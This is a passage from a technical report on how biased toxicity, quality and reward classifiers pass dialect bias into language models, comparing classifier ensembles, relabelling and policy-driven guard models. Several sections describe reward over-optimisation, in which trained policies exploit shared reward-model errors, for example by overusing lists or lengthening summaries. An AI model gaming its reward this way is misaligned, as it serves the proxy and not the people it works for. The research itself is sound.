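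Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for the tools that replace Perspective.

| Requirement | What it asks of the tool or its maintainers |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, with a fixed version |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being valid |
| Contextuality | Take the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation into account |
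| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and annotation rules to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
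| Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish the findings and the changes made |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder's exit can't end the service |

The independence requirement addresses circular evaluation most directly. Hartmann and colleagues find that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. For example, OpenAI's moderation service uses a "latest" label, and the model it refers to can change. Guard models let developers write their own definition of harm into the prompt, but developers don't track prompt versions carefully.

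The requirements can also conflict with privacy, because they involve collecting more data about speakers and their targets to account for context, and publishing more about annotators for transparency. Hartmann and colleagues have not built such a tool or estimated its cost.

### When the corpus and the filter are secret

Outsiders can always test the finished model, for example by asking it the same questions in two dialects. Hartmann and colleagues write that newer methods make such audits practical with relatively few queries. These tests can show a difference in treatment but not its cause, which might be a filter, a reward model or the scarcity of the dialect on the web. If the developer has said that it used a particular public classifier, outsiders can test that too. They can sometimes rebuild a filter from its published description, as Gururangan and colleagues did for GPT-3.

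European disclosure rules add only a little. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One section requires a general description of how the provider removed illegal content, and mentions "model-based classifiers" as a possible measure. But most rude or toxic language is legal, and the section expressly excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make a model more capable. A provider can therefore complete it without mentioning a toxicity filter for legal text or a quality classifier.

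Other parts of the form come closer to requiring disclosure of classifiers. Providers that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate their general approach to selecting it, which could lead some of them to mention a filter. Providers must also report AI feedback used in reinforcement learning, but not AI models that only clean or enrich data. The Commission never requires them to report a classifier's version, threshold or error rates. It says it designed the form to protect confidential details of how providers curate their data.

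Many providers have also been slow to publish summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it.

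One of the 46 is gpt-oss, for which OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters. The lab gives an A for transparency to Apertus, whose developers described their toxicity filter openly, and a C+ to GPT-6 Astra. These grades mostly reflect how well providers completed the form, so an outsider may be unable to identify the classifier or repeat its decisions even when a model gets a top grade.

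## Does using several classifiers reduce it?

Combining several classifiers (an ensemble) can remove mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they all make. Classifiers for toxicity, text quality and human preference share many of their mistakes. A combined label can also widen the gap between dialects even as the total number of errors falls. Nobody seems to have trained a language model on the combined labels of several classifiers and measured its bias about dialect or identity.

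### Ways to combine verdicts

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which flags a text if more than half of the classifiers flag it. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missing toxic text can flag anything that at least one classifier flags, as Maini and colleagues did in effect when they took the higher of two scores. If the main concern is losing good text, the developer can require all the classifiers to agree before flagging it.

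Developers can also average the scores and then apply a threshold. An average uses more information than a vote, but one extreme score can outweigh the others. Scores of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.30 average 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the text even though two of the three scores are below it.

For reward models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the rewards *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>k</sub>:

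- average reward: the mean of *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>k</sub>
- worst-case reward: the lowest of *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>k</sub>
- uncertainty-penalised reward: the mean − *λ* · the variance

Under the worst-case rule, a policy gains nothing by exploiting errors in only some of the reward models. The uncertainty penalty, weighted by *λ*, lowers the reward for answers whose scores differ between models.

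Both of these cautious rules protect against answers that one model overrates, but they can penalise acceptable answers that one model underrates. Suppose three reward models all score an answer in mainstream English at 1.0, but score the same answer in AAE at 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. Both versions average 1.0, so using the average reward favours neither. The worst-case reward for the AAE version is 0.6. With a *β* of 0.1, using that reward shifts the odds towards mainstream English by a factor of about 55. With the same *β*, an uncertainty penalty with *λ* = 0.5, a value that worked well for Coste and colleagues, shifts them by a factor of about 1.7.

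Real reward models score AAE differently from one another, as they did on the human-written pairs that Mire and colleagues tested. The worst-case rule would tend to follow whichever model scored AAE lowest.

Taking the lowest reward also makes sense only if the models use the same scale, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

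### Three classifiers and one dialect

Suppose that three classifiers each wrongly flag 20% of harmless text in a dialect. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them flag the same harmless text is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

A majority vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Flagging a text when any classifier flags it raises the rate to 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

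If a shared trigger, such as a reclaimed slur, causes all three classifiers to mislabel the same 10% of texts, each classifier must also mislabel about 11% of the other texts to have an overall error rate of 20%. If these remaining errors are independent, a majority vote mislabels 13.1% of all the texts. If all the errors fall on the same texts, no rule for combining the labels reduces the error rate.

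| Errors on harmless dialect text | Flag if any flags | Majority vote | Flag only if all flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Shared trigger on 10% of texts, otherwise independent | 36.8% | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| All on the same texts | 20% | 20% | 20% |

What a language model learns about the dialect also depends on the errors on sentences outside it. The classifier in the earlier worked example wrongly flagged 4% of harmless sentences outside the dialect. A majority vote among three such classifiers with independent errors lowers this rate to about 0.5%. The dialect's error rate goes from 5 times the rate outside it to 22 times.

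The next table shows each rule's results on the same corpus of a million sentences, 2% of them in the dialect. Each classifier still catches 80% of toxic sentences, and their errors are independent except on harmless dialect text.

| Labels | Dialect's share of kept text | Dialect's share of flagged text | Flagged share divided by kept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1.68% | 5.68% | 3.4 |
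| Majority vote, independent errors | 1.81% | 5.62% | 3.1 |
| Majority vote, shared trigger | 1.75% | 6.55% | 3.7 |
| Majority vote, all dialect errors shared | 1.62% | 8.87% | 5.5 |
| Flag if any flags, independent errors | 1.17% | 6.18% | 5.3 |

A majority vote among classifiers helps somewhat with filtering, unless they share nearly all their errors on the dialect. In conditional training, the vote hardly weakens the false association between the dialect and the "bad" token. If the classifiers share a trigger, the vote strengthens that association, even though total false positives fall from about 41,000 to 6,800.

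Image classifiers show a similar effect. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that combining neural networks improved predictions about faces and medical images more for some demographic groups than for others. This may be because the networks' predictions differed from one another more for some groups than for others. Adjusting the decisions afterwards to make results more equal across groups was particularly effective at reducing the disparity.

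### How independent are the toxicity classifiers?

An ensemble of Perspective, Detoxify and the Dolma filter would combine tools from three developers, but all three derive from Jigsaw's annotation scheme. Detoxify and the Dolma filter do so through Jigsaw's public competitions. If Jigsaw's annotators marked harmless dialect words as toxic, all three classifiers could have learned the same mistake. Their errors probably do not overlap completely, because the tools use different methods and the current version of Perspective also learned from other comments. There seems to be no published measurement of how much their errors on dialect overlap.

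Benchmarks may not reveal the problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. A developer who gave more weight to the classifiers that did best on such a benchmark would therefore favour those whose labels best match the Jigsaw annotators'.

Guard models have more varied origins. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement among three of them on about 308,000 web sentences. Kappa was 0.604 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.340 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.301 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. One reason is that the developers defined harm differently. Among sentences that none of the four pretraining filters had flagged, about 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity.

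Despite this modest agreement, all three guard models flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, as did the Shutterstock list of sexual terms, though some of these flags may be correct. A majority vote among the guard models would not remove the difference. Based on each model's rates, the vote would flag transgender mentions about 2.1 times as often as cisgender ones if the verdicts were independent within each group, and about 1.5 times as often if they overlapped as much as possible.

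Two classifiers can share a bias against a dialect even when their kappa is low, because kappa is calculated over the whole corpus. Suppose they independently flag 5% of ordinary sentences but always flag the same 20% of sentences in the dialect. If the dialect makes up 2% of the corpus, their kappa is only 0.07, close to chance. Yet combining them would not correct any mistakes on the dialect, because both flag the same sentences. To learn whether voting would help a dialect, developers need to compare the classifiers' errors on harmless text in that dialect.

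### Language models make similar mistakes

Developers also use large language models to label text, and these models share many errors even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for whether they had the same developer.

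One way to express the overlap is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

In the example with the shared trigger, *ρ* is 0.44 and the three classifiers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to panels of language models.

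| Panel | Source | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families | Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

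Even unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they would be if the judges made their errors independently. Kohli's judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, and 100 people had labelled each pair. When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

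Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers and found that the errors of frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Adding small open models made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. On one set of pairs, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On a set of safety comparisons, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

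These correlations are averages over general test questions, and neither paper reports them separately for text in a dialect. The formula measures only how much information the panel provides, so it doesn't predict the panel's bias against a group.

### Ensembles of reward models

To reduce reward over-optimisation, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of each model's scoring layer and the order of the data. In place of human judges, they used a larger reward model to label the training comparisons and grade the results. In some experiments, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons.

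Using an ensemble to pick the best of many answers improved the final grade by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the worst-case reward or penalising uncertainty prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but averaging the rewards did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

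This is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors that vary between reward models. It can't show how ensembles affect a bias that the reward models share, because the same model supplied the labels and the grades. If that model had scored AAE lower, all five reward models could have learned to do the same, and the resulting policy would have received higher final grades for avoiding AAE.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built five reward models from each. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs generally did better than those from a single run. On a summarisation task, an automatic judge preferred answers chosen using the more varied ensemble over the starting model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less varied ensemble and 85.3% for the average single reward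 model.

The more varied ensembles still failed when all their members gave higher scores to the same trait. In the human comparisons of helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists, but about half of the policy's answers were after training. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another the policy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy towards unfamiliar kinds of text, which all the reward models score wrongly in the same way.

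African American English could be such a case. All five pretraining runs used C4, and a word-list filter had removed a much larger share of documents in that dialect than of documents in general. The removed text was therefore missing from every run, whatever its random seed.

Combining reward models with different base models might help more. Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model accounts for over a quarter of the variation in how ten reward models rank words. But recent methods often make the models in an ensemble more alike to save computing power. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three scoring layers performed about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists similar designs in which the ensemble's members share most of their parameters. A bias in the shared parameters would affect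 every member.

Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues report testing the trained policies for dialect or identity bias, but scores published by Mire and colleagues give some idea of what averaging rewards would do. On the machine-translated pairs, the 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher than AAE by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, so averaging would preserve the bias. On the human-written pairs, they scored AAE higher by an average of 0.07, so most of the individual biases would cancel out.

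### Combined quality filters

The clearest case of an ensemble in pretraining is *Nemotron-CC* (2024), in which Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA combined three classifiers of text quality, aiming to find more good text than a single classifier would. They repeated FineWeb-Edu's grading of 460,000 web pages with two other language models, then trained one classifier on each set of grades. Both classifiers used the same underlying model to represent the text. The third classifier came from the DCLM dataset and had been trained on examples of instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

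Each of the three classifiers sorted the pages into 20 groups of about equal size, numbered 0 to 19, and each page kept the highest number it received. A page therefore got a low label only if all three ranked it low. This is the same as flagging only what all classifiers flag. In the worked example, that rule made the fewest mistakes on harmless dialect text, with an error rate of 0.8% when the classifiers' errors were independent but 10.1% when the errors shared a trigger.

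Quality classifiers can disagree widely about which pages are good. In one web crawl, Su and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's agreed on only 10.1% of the pages that at least one of them rated as high quality. Their own ensemble labelled 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the individual classifiers in it. Models trained on the ensemble's selection averaged 59.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on a single classifier's selection.

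Classifiers that give their highest scores to different pages may still reject the same ones. One may score textbooks highest and another clear answers to questions, while both give a low score to a casual conversation in AAE. Su and colleagues tested only general abilities, so their results don't show whether the ensemble kept more dialect or whether the trained models handled dialect better.

NVIDIA was still using this ensemble in December 2025. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used only the top three of the five quality levels in its general English web data to train the model. With the original boundaries between levels, a page would be left out only if all three classifiers ranked it in the bottom 60%. According to the same report, the developers found after training had begun that the ensemble was giving high scores to some uninformative translated documents, such as everyday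 conversations and advertisements.

### A separate classifier for a dialect

A developer can also send text in a dialect to a classifier trained for it, instead of letting classifiers vote. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for tweets. A general classifier checked every tweet first. If it flagged a tweet and a dialect detector estimated at least a 60% probability that the tweet was in African American English (AAE), a specialised classifier determined the final label. The specialised classifier was trained first on unlabelled tweets by African American authors and then on the AAE tweets in existing toxicity datasets.

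The system wrongly flagged a somewhat smaller share of harmless AAE tweets than the general classifier alone. The share fell from 22.9% to 18.3% in one collection and from 30.0% to 27.7% in a combination of four. The first collection had only about 17 AAE tweets that annotators had marked as harmless, so the improvement there averaged less than one tweet per run over ten training runs.

The specialised classifier also learned from biased labels, because annotators had marked 84% of the AAE tweets in that first collection as toxic. In one test, Halevy and colleagues' system classified 17 AAE tweets differently from the annotators. The researchers read those tweets and thought the annotators were wrong about six of them. The true improvement may therefore be larger than the measured one.

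Using this method on a pretraining corpus would require a detector that recognises AAE on web pages, and the one Deas and colleagues tested did this poorly. Halevy and colleagues evaluated only the classifiers and did not train a language model on the resulting labels. They concluded that such methods can't fully correct biased data, and that researchers need to relabel existing datasets or create less biased ones.

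## Does relabelling the data reduce it?

Relabelling can remove a classifier's mistakes from the labels, and in one direct comparison it reduced dialect bias more than methods that try to work around bad labels. Developers can correct the examples the classifier learned from, which changes its future scores, or the labels in the corpus, which changes what the next model learns. An existing language model doesn't change until developers retrain it on the new labels. Most of the research concerns the classifier.

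### Correcting the classifier's own examples

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues used 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections in which Sap and colleagues had found dialect bias. They first tried methods that keep the existing labels. One method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that uses only a tweet's probable dialect, which pushes the classifier to rely on other features. Other methods discard tweets that are easy to classify, because a classifier may be using a superficial cue to get them right.

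The researchers then corrected some of the labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in mainstream English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets originally labelled toxic. The table compares classifiers trained in each way. Its last three columns come from a separate sample of 12,000 tweets by users who had stated their race.

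| Training | False positives on AAE tweets | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| On a random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| On the hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| On the relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

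Relabelling produced the lowest false-positive rate and the smallest ratio between the two groups of authors. Training on the hardest third came close to that false-positive rate but made the ratio worse. Zhou and colleagues concluded that relabelling was more effective than debiasing a classifier trained on biased labels.

The advantage is modest, though. If African American authors' share of the 12,000 tweets matched their share of the survey's participants, they wrote about 1,100 of them, and relabelling cleared only about 22 more than ordinary training did. All the corrections were also from toxic to non-toxic, so relabelling 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets would presumably have made the classifier less likely to flag the dialect too. The researchers did not report that comparison. Most of the corrections do seem right, since the researchers agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

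Zhou and colleagues strongly advise against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because its training data probably contained little AAE. Some of its translations also changed more than the dialect, including one that replaced a slur with "guy".

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the alternatives work. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing features that indicate AAE. They reported a substantial fall in false positives on AAE, but Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement as small.

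### A few human labels among many machine labels

A developer who can't afford to relabel everything might collect a small number of better labels. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) tested this at DeepMind on about 925,000 comments from Civil Comments. They used classifiers trained on other parts of the collection to label 878,620 of the comments, and kept the human labels on the remaining 46,232. The machine labels were more biased against identity groups than the human ones.

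They then trained toxicity classifiers on this mixture in several ways. The most accurate classifiers learned first from all the labels and then from the human labels alone. Their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, was about 94.9%. Classifiers trained only on the human labels, or on all the labels mixed together, had AUCs between 94.2% and 94.3%.

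No strategy was best on all three fairness measures. The fine-tuned classifiers did best on two of them, but those two also reward general accuracy. The third compares a random harmless comment that mentions an identity group with one that doesn't. An unbiased classifier would score the one that mentions the group higher half the time. The classifiers did so 67.7% to 68.2% of the time, and the one that had never used the machine labels was the least biased.

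The labelling classifiers had learned from the same pool of Civil Comments annotators who supplied the human labels, which is probably why the human labels made so little difference. Using the annotators' own labels removes errors that the classifiers added, but not any bias that the annotators had. Zhou and colleagues instead changed the labels they suspected of being wrong.

The benefit also depended on how accurate the machine labels were. When Nanda and colleagues used labels that were 95.5% accurate instead of 95%, the gain from fine-tuning fell from 0.6 percentage points to 0.1.

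### Restoring what a filter removed

In the worked example of a million sentences, the classifier flagged 81,040, of which 41,040 were harmless. Suppose reviewers read flagged sentences and restore the harmless ones. The table shows the results if they review all the flagged sentences, if they review only those in the dialect, and if they review all of them but recognise 95% of the harmless sentences outside the dialect and only 60% of those in it.

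| Review | Sentences read | Dialect's share of kept text | Dialect's share of flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.68% | 5.68% |
| All flagged sentences | 81,040 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Flagged dialect sentences only | 4,600 | 2.08% | 1.04% |
| All flagged sentences, by reviewers who know the dialect less well | 81,040 | 1.85% | 5.35% |

A full and accurate review returns the dialect's share to exactly 2%. It also removes the false association that conditional training would otherwise teach the model, because the dialect is then equally common after the "good" and "bad" tokens.

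Reviewing only the dialect takes about 6% of the work but overcorrects slightly. For filtering, the difference between 2% and 2.08% hardly matters. But with conditional training, the dialect would be only half as common after the "bad" token as after the "good" one, so the model would learn to treat the dialect as a sign of good text. Reviewers could avoid this by checking the same proportion of flagged sentences in both groups, though a partial review would leave some of the original bias.

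In every case, the 10,000 toxic sentences that the classifier missed stay in the training data, because reviewers read only the flagged text. To find them, reviewers would have to read the unflagged text, where only about one sentence in 92 is toxic.

A pretraining corpus is too large for such a review, so developers would have to train a new classifier on a corrected sample. The new labels would then contain that classifier's mistakes.

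### Who supplies the new labels

The choice of reviewers matters, as the last row of the table shows. The reviewers restored nearly all the harmless text outside the dialect, but the dialect was still 2.9 times as common in the flagged text as in the kept text, down from 3.4 times before the review.

Annotators' beliefs can affect how they label text. In two online studies, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Relabelling by a similar mix of people could therefore reproduce both kinds of error.

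One remedy is to recruit annotators from the groups concerned. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three groups of American raters judge the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and one as neither. Each comment received five ratings from each group, 382,500 ratings in all.

The African American raters and the control group differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and the figure for the LGBTQ raters was almost the same. With only five ratings per group, some of these differences are surely due to chance. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the groups' averages matched.

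The disagreements went in both directions, so the new raters were not simply more tolerant. All five control raters but none of the African American raters found this remark toxic: "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist." The verdicts were reversed on a comment that drew attention to a killer's race. Overall, African American raters were slightly less likely than the control group to see insults and more likely to see threats.

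Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each group's ratings. The one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was better than the control version at distinguishing harmless comments containing "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim" from toxic comments without those words. The one trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Labels from one affected group can therefore reduce one bias and increase another.

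The study doesn't show who should label AAE, because its comments were chosen for what they mentioned, not for their dialect. It also doesn't settle whose judgment should count when groups disagree, which Goyal and colleagues say needs more research.

### How often, and at what cost

Some classifiers aged much faster than others, so the evidence on ageing gives no reason to relabel on a fixed schedule. A developer could instead have people label a small new sample regularly, and relabel more widely only when the classifier's error rate rises.

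Human annotators would need about 3,200 hours to produce the ratings that Goyal and colleagues collected, at half a minute per rating. Rescoring a corpus with a small classifier like FineWeb-Edu's takes little compute compared with pretraining.

Funding for regular updates is harder to find than funding for a single project. Hartmann and colleagues argue that one-off funding can't support a tool that must be revalidated as language changes, and that research grants end too soon to maintain it.

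An updated classifier may also repeat its predecessor's errors if it learns from the same annotations. Hartmann and colleagues note a warning in Detoxify's documentation about bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups". Retraining Detoxify on the same Jigsaw data would probably reproduce that bias. Updates can still correct some errors, however, as Perspective's did with many false positives.

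A reward model can pass on errors that come from the language model it is built from, as well as errors in its labels. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between Llama's and Gemma's preferences for "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size. So a developer who collects new preferences but builds the next reward model on a larger language model from the same family may bring back the old leaning. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so training all of a reward model's weights might close the gap with fewer comparisons than they needed.

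### New preferences for a reward model

Some developers already collect new labels in rounds. They ask people to compare the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on these comparisons, then train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds on a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

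The reward model's scores moved closer to the judge's with each round, because the new comparisons covered the kinds of answers the policy had begun to write. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, and restarting the policy each round from the model as it was before any reinforcement learning. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited an earlier reward model's errors, even with a better reward model. This is the most direct evidence here that correcting a scorer may not correct a model already trained on it.

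Keeping all the old comparisons is less attractive when norms have changed. After four rounds, three quarters of the labels would follow the earlier standard. Wolf and colleagues could not observe this problem, because their judge never changed.

Their method could also miss a dialect bias. If only 0.5% of the policy's answers were in AAE, about ten of the 1,000 pairs in a round would include one, so even perfectly fair annotators could provide little information about the dialect.

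Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used new comparisons to correct the training examples instead. They began with prompts paired with unreliable answers from small language models or from people under time pressure. They split the examples in half, fine-tuned a model on each half, and had each model write new answers for the other half. A judge compared each new answer with the old one, and they used these comparisons to replace up to 15% of the answers per round in the main experiments. They then fine-tuned the original base model again on the revised set.

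This worked better than direct preference optimisation, which trains the existing model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With unreliable comparisons, it needed a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty prevented the large changes needed to remove errors the model had already learned. Starting again from the base model avoided this conflict. Replacing answers without any judge made the results worse.

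The procedure improves the examples as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. A judge could do this overall but not for answers in a particular dialect. If annotators usually prefer the mainstream version of two equally good answers, each round would replace more of the AAE answers, and the model would be retrained on the replacements. Ye and colleagues tested the procedure on mathematics, database code and instruction following, so their experiments don't show how often this would happen. People also chose fewer of the new answers in the second round, so the benefit may shrink with repetition.

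### Policies that a guard model reads

Some guard models let developers change the standard without collecting new labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a written policy together with the text to be judged, so a developer can edit the policy and run the model again. An ordinary classifier learns the policy from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when the policy changes.

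A guard model has to learn to follow the policy it is given instead of a fixed idea of harm. In *DynaGuard* (2025), training on ordinary safety examples raised a model's F1 score from 41.0 to 79.6 on a standard safety test, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on a test with user-written policies. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guard models that reason before answering did 3–4% better on custom policies than those that don't. The training data for *AdaGuard* (2026) includes cases where the recorded interaction stays the same but a permission or exception in the policy changes, so the model has to learn how the policy affects the verdict.

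These models still make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time when it had to apply several policies at once. A single wrong verdict counted as failure, so a model with 86% accuracy on each of five policies would score about the same if its errors were independent. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

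A developer could write into the policy that AAE grammar is harmless and that reclaimed slurs need to be judged in context. Human annotators changed their judgments when given similar information in the experiment by Sap and colleagues. But the published results for these guard models don't include false-positive rates for AAE, so it is unclear how well the models would follow such an instruction.

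Cost limits the use of reasoning guard models on large corpora. To reduce this cost in its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the reasoning model reviews. Anything the small classifiers miss is never checked against the policy, just as the 10,000 missed sentences in the worked example never reached the reviewers. For pretraining data, a developer could have the guard model label a sample and train a small classifier to imitate it. The developer could then produce new labels cheaply after revising the policy, but the corpus would again depend on a fixed classifier.

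### Training the language model again

A revised policy can change what a chatbot's guard model blocks overnight, but it doesn't change the chatbot's weights. If the chatbot has learned to avoid a dialect, a more permissive guard model won't make it write the dialect more often.

Pretraining a new model on the corrected corpus is the most thorough remedy. Training the old model further takes less compute, but the result depends on the mix of text. In the worked example, the dialect makes up 9.3% of the 41,040 restored sentences, a far higher share than in the original corpus. A model trained further on these sentences alone could end up using the dialect too often. Mixing in text that the filter had kept would reduce this risk.

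Retraining from an earlier model can also preserve older errors. Ye and colleagues restarted from the base model in each round, which discarded the effects of earlier fine-tuning but kept those of pretraining. If a filter had removed most of a dialect from the pretraining corpus, every round would start from a model that had seen little of that dialect.

None of the studies cited here directly tests whether periodic relabelling reduces inheritance. Such a test would need one language model trained on the old labels, another trained from scratch on the corrected ones, and a third trained on the old labels and then on the corrected ones. If the second and third models received equal amounts of training, any difference between them on harmless dialect text would show how much of the old classifier's influence had survived the correction.
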